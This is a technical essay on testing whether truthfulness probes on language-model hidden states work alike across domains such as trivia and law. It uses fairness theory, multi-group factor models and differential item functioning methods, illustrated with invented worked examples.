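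The table gives several possible sets of law scores. The trivia scores and the threshold of 1 are as before.

| Law: false, true | Difference from trivia | AUROC in law | True accepted | False accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1), N(2, 1) | none | 0.92 | 84% | 16% |
| N(−1.5, 1), N(0.5, 1) | lower intercept | 0.92 | 31% | 0.6% |
| N(0, 0.5), N(1, 0.5) | loading and error both halved | 0.92 | 50% | 2% |
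| N(0, 2), N(2, 2) | error doubled | 0.76 | 69% | 31% |
| N(0, 1), N(0.5, 1) | loading cut to 0.5 | 0.64 | 31% | 16% |
| N(0, 1), N(−2, 1) | loading reversed | 0.08 | 0.1% | 16% |

AUROC does reveal when a loading shrinks while the error stays the same, and it reveals a reversed loading especially well. The last row resembles the reversal that Vicidomini found on negated facts. A very low value in a transfer matrix is therefore good evidence that the score works differently in the two domains. A moderately low value is harder to interpret, because a weaker loading and a noisier score can produce the same AUROC. A matrix of high values is compatible with any of the first three rows.

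An intercept difference could explain why Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers needed a higher threshold on sentences that OPT-6.7b generated.

### Comparing across domains

AUROC becomes sensitive to the intercept if the positive case comes from one group and the negative case from the other, as *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) proposes. In the first law example, a true trivia statement scores higher than a false legal one 99% of the time, but a true legal statement scores higher than a false trivia one only 64% of the time. If the scores were invariant given the gold label, both figures would equal the within-domain AUROC, which is 0.92 in both domains.

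Pooling the domains is a poor substitute for reporting the four figures separately. With equal numbers of true and false statements from each domain, the pooled AUROC is the average of the four, 0.87. From that number alone, the probe looks slightly weaker, and a reader can't tell that true legal statements barely outrank false trivia.

Kallus and Zhou developed their measure for scores that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. They trained a model on data about defendants whom courts had assessed with COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, and measured how often it ranked a person who did not reoffend as safer than one who committed another violent crime. Within groups, AUROC was 0.74 for Black defendants and 0.70 for white defendants, so the score seemed, if anything, slightly better for Black defendants. But when a Black defendant was compared with a white one, the model ranked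 the pair correctly 81% of the time if the white defendant was the one who did not reoffend, and only 60% of the time if the Black defendant was.

Yet the same score was well calibrated in both groups, meaning that defendants with a predicted risk of, say, 30% reoffended at about the same rate in each group. It isn't obvious how both findings can be true.

### Why calibration conflicts with invariance

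Invariance concerns the score a statement gets, given whether it is true. A user has only the score and wants to know how likely the statement is to be true. For comparing domains, calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same probability of truth in every domain. Fairness researchers call these separation and sufficiency, respectively. Benger and Ligett note in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* that the two properties are incompatible except in trivial cases.

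Take a probe that is perfectly invariant given the gold label, with false statements at N(0, 1) and true ones at N(2, 1) in both domains. If p is the share of statements in a domain that are true, Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a statement with score s is true:

odds = p / (1 − p) × exp(2s − 2)

A score of 1 is equally common among true and false statements, so the exponential equals 1 and the probability that the statement is true stays at the base rate. A statement that scores 1 has an 80% chance of being true in a domain where 80% of statements are true, and a 40% chance in one where 40% are. A statement in the second domain has to score about 1.9 to reach an 80% chance.

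Converting the score into a probability doesn't help. A logistic probe trained on data in which half the statements are true learns the formula with p = 0.5, and it outputs 0.8 when s is about 1.7. Of the statements with that output, 94% are true in the first domain and 73% in the second. The probe scores true statements the same way in both domains, and false statements too, but an output of 0.8 still implies a different chance of truth in each domain.

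Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that no scoring method escapes this. A short argument gives the idea. Suppose the scores are probabilities and each domain is calibrated, so that 70% of the statements scored 0.7 are true, and so on. The average score in a domain then equals p. If true statements average y and false ones average x, we have

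py + (1 − p)x = p

and therefore

p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in two domains, the right-hand side is the same, so p must be too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1 and the fraction is undefined. The argument uses only the average scores for true and false statements, so even a much weaker requirement than invariance conflicts with calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score nearly meets all the conditions, then either the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect.

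For a fixed threshold, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that is useful for checking claims about a probe. In terms of truth, it reads

false-acceptance rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × true-acceptance rate

where v is the share of accepted statements that are true. Suppose a developer reports that 90% of accepted statements are true in both domains, and that the probe accepts 84% of the true ones. If 80% of statements are true in the first domain and 40% in the second, the probe must be accepting 37% of false statements in the first and 6% in the second. The matching 90% figures rule out equal error rates.

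Chouldechova used the equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS. ProPublica had found that the tool wrongly labeled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones, and the company behind it replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, a label that is equally reliable for both groups must have unequal error rates, so both sides could be right about the numbers.

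The conflict between invariance and calibration is easy to miss on probe benchmarks, because many are built so that about half the statements in every domain are true. Equal base rates are one of the two exceptions, so a probe can be both invariant and calibrated on the benchmark but lose its calibration when applied to real material. If a probe is equally calibrated in two domains with different base rates, that is evidence that its scores are not invariant given truth.

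### The same conflict in psychometrics

Psychologists faced this problem decades before computer scientists did. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces it to arguments about college and employment tests in the United States after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1968, Anne Cleary called a test biased if predictions of students' grades from their scores were consistently too high or too low for some group. Her definition requires calibration for each group, with grades in the role that truth has for probes.

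Three years later, Darlington rewrote Cleary's criterion and several rivals as statements about correlations. Let a be the correlation between group and outcome, and r the correlation between score and outcome. Cleary's criterion requires the correlation between group and score to be a/r. Requiring instead that group have no further link with the score once the outcome is known gives ar. With a = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the first criterion demands a correlation of 0.4 and the second a correlation of 0.1. If r is positive, they agree only when a = 0 or r = 1, which are equal base rates and perfect prediction again. (The correlation form of Cleary's criterion holds only for normally distributed variables.)

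These results treat the outcome as what the test measures. In 1997 Roger Millsap extended the conflict to unobserved constructs, showing that measurement invariance and equal prediction are incompatible except in some unusual cases. In *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) complain that psychologists nevertheless kept citing equal prediction as evidence of invariance.

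They also argue that invariance is a better definition of an unbiased test than equal prediction, which depends on which outcome the tester chooses and when it is measured. A tester can even achieve equal prediction by adding questions that are biased against the lower-scoring group. Biasing a probe's scores can have the same effect. In the example with base rates of 80% and 40%, subtracting 0.9 from every score in the second domain makes a given score mean the same probability of truth in both. But true statements in the second domain then average 1.1 instead of 2, only because of their subject.

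When tests are used on people, giving up equal prediction has a real drawback, and using group membership to correct for it may be unfair. Borsboom and colleagues quote the statistician Howard Wainer, who distinguished tests used as measurements from tests used as contests. A doctor reading a diagnostic test should use whatever is known about the patient's group, but a college shouldn't prefer one of two applicants with equal scores because of their mothers' education. Checking statements is measurement in Wainer's sense, and a legal statement isn't owed the same treatment as a trivial one. So someone using a probe can require invariance and then calculate the probability of truth separately for each domain, if they have some idea of the base rate.

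### When the construct comes in degrees

So far, every true statement has had the same value on the construct. That suits truth, but a tester may want the score to measure how strongly the model believes a statement. Comparing statements with the same gold label then no longer holds the construct fixed, because the model may believe some of them more strongly than others.

Borsboom and colleagues give a numerical example about two groups of candidates that applies directly to probes. Suppose strength of belief is 1 for 80% of true legal statements and 2 for the other 20%, with the proportions reversed for true trivia. In both domains, the probe's score is the strength of belief plus an error with standard deviation 1, so the probe is perfectly invariant. A threshold of 0 wrongly rejects 16% of the statements believed at strength 1 and 2% of those believed at strength 2, whatever their domain.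 But it rejects 13% of true legal statements and only 5% of true trivia, because more of the legal statements are close to the threshold.

The effect can be large. Simulations used tests that were all built to be invariant, and two groups that differed by one standard deviation on the construct. When the test selected the top 5% or 25% of cases overall, the share of suitable candidates who were accepted differed between the groups by 5 to 10 percentage points. With less reliable tests, the share of accepted candidates who were suitable differed by as much as 20 points.

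Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, corrected some errors in the 2008 proofs and showed that the main result doesn't depend on bell curves or a linear model. It requires only that the chance of acceptance rise steadily with the construct and that the groups' distributions belong to a broad family of single-peaked shapes. They also distinguish it from the results on COMPAS by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova, who start from equal error rates and find that unequal base rates make the predictive values differ. In the 2008 result, the error rates themselves generally differ, even though the test treats any two cases with the same value on the construct alike.

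A gap in acceptance rates between true trivia and true holdings is therefore evidence against a probe for truth, but not necessarily against a probe for belief. To test a belief probe, we would have to compare statements that the model believes equally strongly, which we can't identify from an answer key.

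## Testing several probes together with a multi-group factor model

An answer key doesn't show how strongly a model believes a statement, but a tester can estimate this from the scores of several probes. Each probe makes its own errors, so variation shared by all the scores is more likely to reflect the strength of belief. Factor analysis attributes this shared variation to an unobserved variable, called a factor, and estimates how strongly each probe's score depends on it, which is the probe's loading. A multi-group factor model does this in several domains at once and tests whether the loadings, intercepts and error variances are equal across them.

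### Cases, indicators and groups

Psychologists usually fit multi-group factor models to people's answers to questions. With language models, a tester has to decide what replaces the people, and there are two obvious options.

| | Human test | Statements as cases | Models as cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | a person | a statement | a language model |
| Indicator | a question | a probe | a question |
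| Groups | countries, for example | knowledge domains | kinds of model, or models and people |
| What equal parameters would show | the questions work alike in each country | the probes work alike in each domain | the questions work alike for each kind of respondent |

A factor model can test whether a probe's scores mean the same thing in trivia and law only if the cases are statements. If the cases are language models, it tests something else, such as whether a questionnaire about caution works equally well for large and small models.

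That design also has too few cases. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, put 300 questions to each of 25 models 30 times. This produced about 225,000 responses, but repeated runs of one model aren't independent, so Contreras weighted them to give an effective sample of 25. With so few cases, one developer's models can change the results a lot. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the loadings on verbosity, one of the five factors, had a similarity of only 0.61 to the original loadings, on a scale where 0.95 counts as equivalent.

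Adding models has limited benefit because many of them share a base model. A public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many built on a very small number of base models, according to a 2026 position paper by Sühr and colleagues. Rewording the prompts doesn't create new cases either. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), comparing runs across prompts tests the reliability of the answers, not invariance.

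Statements are easy to collect, but they can be near-duplicates. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" share a subject and a template, so a tester should group such sentences when estimating standard errors. The results apply only to the language model whose hidden states the probes read, so the whole test has to be repeated for any other model.

### Building the probes and scoring the statements

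A one-factor model needs at least four probes before its fit can be tested in a single domain, and they shouldn't be near-copies. Two logistic regressions trained on the same sentences at neighbouring layers will agree partly because they learned the same accidents. An invented set for a 32-layer model might look like this:

| Probe | Method | Layer | Training sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | difference of means | 13 | cities |
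| B | logistic regression | 17 | chemical elements |
| C | general truth direction, separated from polarity | 15 | animals |
| D | small neural network | 21 | word meanings |

Each training set would contain negated and affirmative sentences. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares six probing methods, including those for A and C, on 16 models and is a good place to look for alternatives.

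The tester should choose layers using statements that are not used in the rest of the test. *Don't Ask* (2026), which builds probes for states such as interest and wellbeing, selects the layer that best separates high from low examples in its evaluation texts, and acknowledges that the separation measured on those texts is therefore optimistic. Its results are also a reason to check how a model's hidden states are scaled. Gemma 3 concentrates much of their variation in one coordinate, and without a correction, the separation collapsed or changed sign over whole ranges of layers.

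All four probes then score the same new statements, say 1,000 from trivia and 1,000 from law. Half of each set should be true, and known nuisance variables should be balanced as far as possible.

Rescaling the scores at this point can ruin the test. Subtracting each probe's trivia mean and dividing by its trivia standard deviation is fine, as long as the same two numbers are used for law. Standardising each domain separately would give both domains a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, erasing much of the difference the test is meant to detect.

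### Fitting the model step by step

For probe i in domain j, the model is

Sᵢⱼ = νᵢⱼ + λᵢⱼη + εᵢⱼ

where η is the factor and each probe has its own intercept, loading and error. The factor has no natural units, so the usual practice is to start by setting its mean to 0 and its variance to 1 in each domain.

Four probes give 4 means, 4 variances and 6 covariances per domain, or 28 numbers for two domains. The configural model fits these numbers with 4 loadings, 4 intercepts and 4 error variances per domain, or 24 parameters for two domains. This leaves the model 4 degrees of freedom, the number of ways it could fail to fit the data.

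We can see what those four ways are by looking at the correlations. If one factor explains everything the probes share, the correlation between two probes is the product of their standardised loadings, and therefore

r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃

This gives two conditions per domain. If these conditions fail badly, the four probes share more than one thing, so there isn't yet a common factor to compare.

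Each further step makes one set of parameters equal across the domains.

| Model | Change from the previous model | Parameters | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| configural | | 24 | 4 |
| metric | 4 loadings equated, factor variance in law freed | 21 | 7 |
| scalar | 4 intercepts equated, factor mean in law freed | 18 | 10 |
| strict | 4 error variances equated | 14 | 14 |

The freed parameters let the domains differ on the construct itself. For example, once the loadings are equal, the scale set for trivia also applies to law, so the model can estimate whether strength of belief varies more among legal statements than among trivia statements.

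### How much misfit to accept

The standard test uses χ², which measures how far the observed means and covariances are from those the model implies. Going from the metric to the scalar model adds three degrees of freedom. If the intercepts are equal, χ² will rise by more than 7.8 only 5% of the time, so a larger rise is evidence against equality.

But χ² also grows with the sample size. Suppose all four probes give false statements scores from N(0, 1) and true ones scores from N(2, 1), with independent errors, except that one probe scores every legal statement 0.1 lower. Equating the intercepts across domains then raises χ² by about 5 on average with 500 statements per domain, and by about 78 with 20,000. Since no domains are exactly alike, a tester can easily generate enough statements for the test to reject almost any claim of equality.

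In 2002, Cheung and Rensvold examined 20 other measures of fit in simulations and recommended three whose changes don't depend on sample size. The best known is the comparative fit index:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

where df is the degrees of freedom and the subscript 0 marks a model in which the probes are uncorrelated. If χ² is 20 with 10 degrees of freedom, and the uncorrelated model has 1,175 with 12, CFI is 1 − 10/1,163, or 0.991. Under their rule, a step fails if it lowers CFI by more than 0.01.

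*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* gives a combined rule for samples larger than 300, based on Chen's 2007 simulations. The loadings count as unequal if CFI falls by more than 0.01 and either RMSEA rises by more than 0.015 or SRMR rises by more than 0.03. RMSEA measures misfit per degree of freedom, and SRMR measures the typical gap between observed and implied correlations. The CFI limit for intercepts is also 0.01.

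Other researchers use different limits. Meade, Johnson and Braddy, in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, found that 0.002 worked well in their simulations, while *Validation of the French fear of missing out (FoMO) scale* allows 0.02. Using the four invented probes again, we can calculate how far one probe's intercept can shift before each limit detects it. The last column applies a threshold of 1 to that probe, which accepts 84% of true trivia statements.

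| Largest accepted fall in CFI | Largest undetected shift | True legal statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.11 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 77% |
| 0.02 | 0.35 | 74% |

These figures hold only for this example, but the calculation is easy to repeat with real loadings. It is more useful than a fixed limit because it puts the misfit in terms that matter to someone using a threshold. The usual limit is even less reliable if the tester first turns each probe's score into a yes or no. Khademi (2023) found that limit inadequate for detecting unequal intercepts in simulated right-or-wrong questions.

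The criteria can disagree considerably on real data. In *Invariance and item bias of the Mental Health Continuum Short-Form*, a study of first-year students in South Africa, setting the intercepts equal for men and women lowered CFI by only 0.003. But it raised χ² by 35 with 11 extra degrees of freedom, above the usual limit of about 20.

A small fall in CFI means little if the configural model fits badly. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, argues that researchers routinely neglect to test the configural model properly, and that they should rely on a few of the best indicators instead of many mediocre ones. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) rejected a configural model with a CFI of 0.894 when comparing real respondents with simulated ones, but accepted one with a CFI of 0.827 when comparing men and women. It then took a further fall of 0.01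 as a sign that the loadings were equal for men and women. Researchers usually want a CFI of at least 0.95, so those loadings come from a model that doesn't describe the data well.

### What the shared factor might be

A well-fitting model can still mislead, because the factor is simply whatever the probes have in common.

Probes trained on the same data can learn the same shortcut, which raises the correlation between them. In the running example, every pair of probes has a correlation of 0.5. If A and B had both learned a shortcut from city sentences, their correlation on trivia might be 0.7. The product r₁₂r₃₄ would then be 0.35 and the other two products 0.25, so a single factor would no longer fit. If the shortcut had no effect on legal sentences, A and B would also appear to have larger loadings in trivia than in law, even though both respond to truth equally well in the two domains.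 The tester can retrain A or B on different sentences, or let their errors correlate in the model, which uses one degree of freedom per domain.

Training the probes on different sentences reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. All the probes read the same language model, and each layer builds on the one before it, so a legal phrase that distorts the hidden state in layer 13 may still distort it in layer 21.

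The gold labels also complicate the analysis because truth has only two values, while factor models are usually fitted by assuming normally distributed scores. In an equal mixture of true and false statements, a probe's scores form two humps once the averages for true and false statements differ by more than two standard deviations. The covariances still carry information about the loadings, but the usual standard errors and χ² may be wrong, so a tester should use a method that doesn't rely on normality, such as resampling the statements.

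The share of true statements matters too. If p is that share, dᵢ is the gap between probe i's averages for true and false statements, and wᵢₖ is the covariance of probes i and k among statements with the same gold label, their overall covariance is

p(1 − p)dᵢdₖ + wᵢₖ

With a gap of 2, an error variance of 1 and no covariance within each label, the correlation is 0.5 when half the statements are true. With the same probes, it falls to 0.26 when 90% are true. For the same reason, raw loadings are better than standardised ones for comparisons when base rates differ.

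We can also use the term wᵢₖ to check what the factor measures. If truth were all the probes had in common, their scores would be uncorrelated among true statements and among false ones. Suppose instead that each pair of probes has a correlation of 0.3 within each label, perhaps because they all respond to the model's confidence. Every overall correlation is then 0.65, so one factor fits perfectly. Only 77% of the factor's variance comes from truth, but the fit measures don't show that the other 23% comes from something else.

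To find that share, the tester can regress the factor on the gold label G:

η = αⱼ + γⱼG + ζ

Here ζ is the part of the factor that truth doesn't explain. Adding the probability that the language model assigns to its answer, or the perplexity of the sentence, to the factor model as a predictor shows how much of ζ each explains. If truth explains 77% of the factor in trivia and 30% in law, the probes share a factor in both domains, but in law most of that factor reflects something other than truth.

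The regression can also detect an error that the scalar model can't. Suppose all four probes score every legal statement 1.5 lower than a comparable trivia statement. The scalar model can reproduce this perfectly by giving law a lower factor mean, so the intercepts look equal. But half the statements in each domain are true, so the average level of truth is the same. In the regression, the shift appears as an α that is 1.5 lower in law.

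If the probes are meant to measure strength of belief, a lower α could also mean that the model has weaker beliefs about law. The tester needs other evidence to tell, such as whether the model also answers legal questions less consistently.

### When only some parameters are equal

Domains that fail a step may still be comparable. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, used mood ratings from Minnesota and China to show that groups can still be compared on the same scale when a few questions work differently between them. The model can give those questions their own parameters in each group, while the remaining questions share parameters across groups and set the common scale. Psychologists call this partial invariance.

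Researchers often choose which parameters to free by looking at modification indices, which give the expected fall in χ² if a particular parameter no longer has to be equal across groups (Cheung, 2025). In the South African study, equating the intercepts across four language groups lowered CFI by 0.013. Freeing a single parameter reduced the fall to 0.010, just enough to meet the usual limit. Searching for changes that improve a model's fit can easily pick up chance patterns, so a tester should confirm any change on new statements.

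Some analysts set the factor's scale by fixing one probe's loading at 1 in every domain, and the choice of this anchor probe can also mislead. If the anchor's loading actually halves in the law domain, the other three probes' loadings will appear to double there. Repeating the analysis with each probe as the anchor makes it easier to find the one whose loading changed.

Sometimes the scores alone aren't enough to identify the biased probes. If A and B score legal statements 1 point lower relative to C and D, then A and B may be too low in law, or C and D may be too high and the factor mean lower. Both explanations fit the scores equally well. For a truth probe, the tester can use gold labels to choose between them, because the labels show what the factor mean should be.

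Comparing parameters pair by pair is impractical with many domains, since 30 domains make 435 pairs. Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén proposed the alignment method for this situation in 2014. It starts from the configural model and sets each domain's factor mean and variance to keep the differences in loadings and intercepts small. The penalty for each difference grows roughly with its square root, so the solution tends to have a few large differences rather than many small ones.

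For example, suppose all loadings are 1 and the differences in the four probes' average scores, law minus trivia, are 0, 0, 0 and −1. If the factor means are equal, the intercepts differ by the same amounts. Lowering the factor mean in law by 0.25 changes the intercept differences to 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75. A squared penalty is 1 for the first solution and 0.75 for the second, so minimizing it spreads the difference over all four probes. The square-root penalty is 1 for the first solution and about 2.4 for the second, so alignment attributes the whole difference to the fourth probe. This is sensible if most probes work alike in most domains. If legal wording lowers the scores of three of the four probes, alignment will wrongly attribute the difference to the unaffected probe.

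Moderated factor models are more useful when the tester suspects a particular nuisance. They let a probe's parameters depend on a measured attribute x of each statement, such as its length or log perplexity:

νᵢ = νᵢ₀ + νᵢ₁x

λᵢ = λᵢ₀ + λᵢ₁x

The factor's mean and variance can also depend on x. If an intercept difference between trivia and law disappears once the model includes perplexity, unusual wording probably explains the difference, and oddly worded trivia should show the same problem. This works only if the domains overlap on x. If every legal sentence is longer than every trivia sentence, the model can't separate the effect of length from that of law.

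### Human questionnaires given to language models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a multi-group factor model to truthfulness probes. The closest research tests whether questionnaires designed for people work the same way for language models.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 60-question test of five personality traits to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model gave nearly the same answers every time, even at higher randomness settings, so the team had to create variation by assigning 100 personas or fixing the first answer. None of the models' answers had the five-factor structure, with one factor per trait, found in people's answers. With personas, a five-factor model had a comparative fit index (CFI) of at most 0.58.

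That was too low for a multi-group test to make sense, and the team didn't run one. Their conclusion that the test isn't invariant between people and models is therefore based on a failure at the configural stage. Poor fit alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because a five-factor model of people's answers to a similar questionnaire reached a CFI of only 0.71. People and GPT-4 differ more clearly under a model that divides each trait into three parts, which had a CFI of 0.90 for people and 0.55 or less for GPT-4.

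Standard reliability measures did not detect this. Cronbach's alpha, which rises when answers to different questions vary together, was between 0.70 and 0.94 for the three models, but four probes that share a shortcut would also have a high alpha.

The later position paper by Sühr and colleagues gives an example of a loading that differs between people and a model. The statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" is meant to measure open-mindedness. Its loading is 0.60 in people and 0.25 over 100 runs of GPT-4, so the trait explains 36% of the variance in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's. Because the GPT-4 runs were repeated without personas, the paper is comparing differences between people with random variation in one model.

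A truth probe can fail in a more basic way by giving high scores to both a statement and its negation, so any set of statements used for a factor model should include negations. Language models seem to have the same fault when they answer reversed questions. People who agree that they are outgoing tend to disagree that they are reserved. *GYROval* (2026) cites correlations between such pairs of −0.69 to −0.82 in people and +0.61 to +0.81 in language models, which suggests that the models tend to agree with both versions.

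Similar loadings can also arise by chance. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer a work-engagement questionnaire as real Lithuanian employees, then compared the models' loadings with the employees' own. For 10 of the models, the similarity was no greater than random reshuffling of the questions could produce. The risk is high with only four probes. If their loadings are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in trivia but 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in law, the usual similarity measure is still 0.94.

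Some researchers think full invariance is too strict a requirement even for human surveys. *GYROval* describes a dispute over an index of emancipative values. An analysis of survey data found that only the part of the index about pro-choice attitudes was invariant across countries, but Christian Welzel, who created the index, rejects such a strict requirement. One could defend a probe in the same way if its scores predicted something useful in every domain, but this would require evidence beyond the scores.

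Contreras's study shows why such evidence matters. Its five factors had alphas of at least 0.93 and reappeared in a second set of runs. Yet across the 25 models, the average correlation between models' self-reports and people's ratings of their behaviour was 0.09.

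## Testing one probe at a time for differential item functioning

Someone who relies on a single probe may not need to model several. They can test that probe alone for differential item functioning (DIF) by comparing how often it accepts trivia statements with how often it accepts legal statements that match them on the construct. Psychometricians have standard procedures for detecting DIF and judging its size.

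### Matched cases and real differences

A gap between domains can arise without DIF. An invariant belief probe will accept fewer true holdings than true trivia if the model believes more of the holdings weakly. Psychometricians call this gap *impact*, and it disappears once we compare statements that the model believes equally strongly. Dorans and Holland (1992) call this matching "comparing the comparable" in *DIF Detection and Description*.

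DIF isn't always a fault. ETS, the American testing organisation that developed many of these methods, gives the example of a question about breast cancer that women find easier than equally able men do. The question is fair in a nursing exam if all nurses ought to know the answer, but it may be unfair in a test of general knowledge. Maeda and Lu (2025) trained language models to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 school-test questions in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*. Many of the words they linked to DIF came from minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose.

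Whether a gap counts against a probe likewise depends on whether the probe is meant to measure truth or belief.

### The Mantel–Haenszel procedure

Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied an existing method for analysing sets of two-by-two tables to test questions. The tester sorts the cases into strata, so that cases in the same stratum are about equal on the construct. In stratum k, let Aₖ and Bₖ be the numbers of trivia statements that the probe accepts and rejects, Cₖ and Dₖ the same numbers for law, and Nₖ the total. The common odds ratio is

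α = Σ(AₖDₖ / Nₖ) / Σ(BₖCₖ / Nₖ)

A value of 1 means that the odds of acceptance do not differ overall between trivia and matched legal statements, and a value of 2 means that they are twice as high for trivia.

In an invented example, a tester takes only true statements and sorts them into three bands by their total score on the other probes, with 100 statements from each domain in each band.

| Other probes' total | Trivia accepted | Law accepted | AD / N | BC / N | Odds ratio |
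|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 30 | 15 | 12.75 | 5.25 | 2.43 |
| middle | 60 | 40 | 18.00 | 8.00 | 2.25 |
| high | 90 | 75 | 11.25 | 3.75 | 3.00 |
| all bands | 180 | 130 | 42.00 | 17.00 | 2.47 |

ETS converts the odds ratio α to its own scale of question difficulty as −2.35 ln α. Here that gives −2.35 × ln 2.47 = −2.13, and the minus sign means the probe is harder on law.

To test whether chance could explain the difference, the tester compares the number of accepted trivia statements with the number expected if the two domains had equal acceptance rates within each band:

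χ² = (|ΣAₖ − ΣEₖ| − ½)² / ΣVₖ

The expected number Eₖ is the number of trivia statements in the band times the band's overall acceptance rate. The variance Vₖ is the product of the table's four row and column totals, divided by Nₖ²(Nₖ − 1). In the example, the probe accepted 180 trivia statements where 155 were expected, and χ² is 21.0, far above the 5% critical value of 3.84.

Odds ratios are hard to picture, so ETS also describes DIF with a simpler measure, standardisation. It averages the gaps in acceptance rate across strata, weighting each stratum by its number of legal statements. The gaps here are 15, 20 and 15 percentage points, so the probe's acceptance rate is about 17 points lower for true holdings than for matched trivia.

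Both measures can miss DIF that changes direction between bands. If the probe had accepted 45, 60 and 75 legal statements in the three bands, it would have been more lenient on law in the low band and harsher in the high one. Both sums in the formula would be 31.5, so α would be 1. Psychometricians call this non-uniform DIF, while uniform DIF is the same at every level. *Applying the Breslow-Day Test of Trend in Odds Ratio Heterogeneity* (Penfield, 2003) combined the Mantel–Haenszel test with a test for a trend in the odds ratios across bands. In simulations, the combination detected DIF well and raised few false alarms.

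### Logistic regression

In 1990, Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers proposed a method that handles both kinds of DIF. It compares three models of the probability P that the probe accepts a statement:

1. logit P = β₀ + β₁X
2. logit P = β₀ + β₁X + β₂G
3. logit P = β₀ + β₁X + β₂G + β₃XG

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, X is the matching variable, and G is 0 for trivia and 1 for law. If the second model fits significantly better than the first, there is uniform DIF, and if the third fits better than the second, there is non-uniform DIF. Each comparison uses the statistic

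χ² = 2(ln L₂ − ln L₁)

where L₁ and L₂ are the likelihoods of the simpler and the fuller model. The limit is again 3.84.

For the table above, with the bands coded −1, 0 and 1, β₂ is −0.90. Its magnitude matches the log of the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, ln 2.47 = 0.90. Adding G gives a χ² of 22.3 and adding the interaction gives 0.04, so the DIF is uniform. For the variant with 45, 60 and 75 accepted holdings, adding G gives a χ² of 0 and adding the interaction gives about 12.

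This flexibility has a small drawback. Kondratek and Grudniewska (2014) found in *Comparison of Mantel–Haenszel with IRT procedures for DIF detection* that the Mantel–Haenszel test detected uniform DIF better than a likelihood-ratio test from a related family of models. But a tester who doesn't know whether to expect uniform or nonuniform DIF needs the interaction term.

The meaning of a coefficient's sign depends on the software's conventions. *LRDIF_ES* (Fu and Monfils, 2016) describes an ETS program that models the probability of a wrong answer and codes the comparison group as 1, so a positive β₂ means that the question favours the other group.

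Probe scores are continuous, so a tester can also skip the threshold and fit an ordinary linear regression with the score as the outcome. Then β₂ is the difference in intercept and β₃ is the difference in slope, both in score units. *Package 'difR'* (2025), a free collection of DIF methods for the statistical language R, covers continuous scores as well as yes-or-no answers.

### How large is large?

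With enough statements, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so both procedures have rules for judging its size. The Mantel–Haenszel rule uses the ETS value. The logistic rules use the gain in Nagelkerke's R², which measures how well a model predicts the outcome. It ranges from 0, when the model predicts no better than the overall acceptance rate, to 1, when it predicts perfectly.

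| Class | ETS value, ignoring its sign | Gain in R², Jodoin and Gierl | Gain in R², Zumbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| negligible (A) | under 1, or not significantly different from 0 | under 0.035, or not significant | under 0.13 |
| moderate (B) | between A and C | 0.035 to 0.07 | 0.13 to 0.26 |
| large (C) | at least 1.5, and significantly above 1 | 0.07 or more | above 0.26 |
| the invented probe | 2.13: large | 0.038: moderate | 0.038: negligible |

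The same probe falls into three different classes. The limits in the last column come from *A Handbook on the Theory and Methods of Differential Item Functioning (DIF)* (Zumbo, 1999). *lordif* (Choi, Gibbons and Crane, 2011) reports that later studies found these limits too large, so that real DIF went undetected. One of those studies, *Evaluating type I error and power rates using an effect size measure* (Jodoin and Gierl, 2001), proposed the stricter limits. According to Fu and Monfils, Jodoin and Gierl's classes are consistent with the ETS ones, but the two disagree in this example.

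The gain in R² depends on how many statements come from each domain. With five times as many trivia statements and the same acceptance rates, the odds ratio stays at 2.47, but the gain in R² falls to about 0.02 and the DIF counts as negligible. Since testers usually have far more trivia statements than legal ones, the odds ratio is the safer measure for comparing domains.

The requirement for class C becomes stricter as the standard error grows. In the approximate version given in *DIF*, a help page for the test-analysis program Winsteps, the log odds ratio must exceed 0.43 by two standard errors. In the example, the standard error is 0.20, so the limit is 0.82, and the log odds ratio of 0.90 exceeds it. With half as many statements and the same percentages, the standard error would be 0.28 and the limit 0.98, so the probe would be in class B. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning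 Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the C rule often misses DIF even in large samples.

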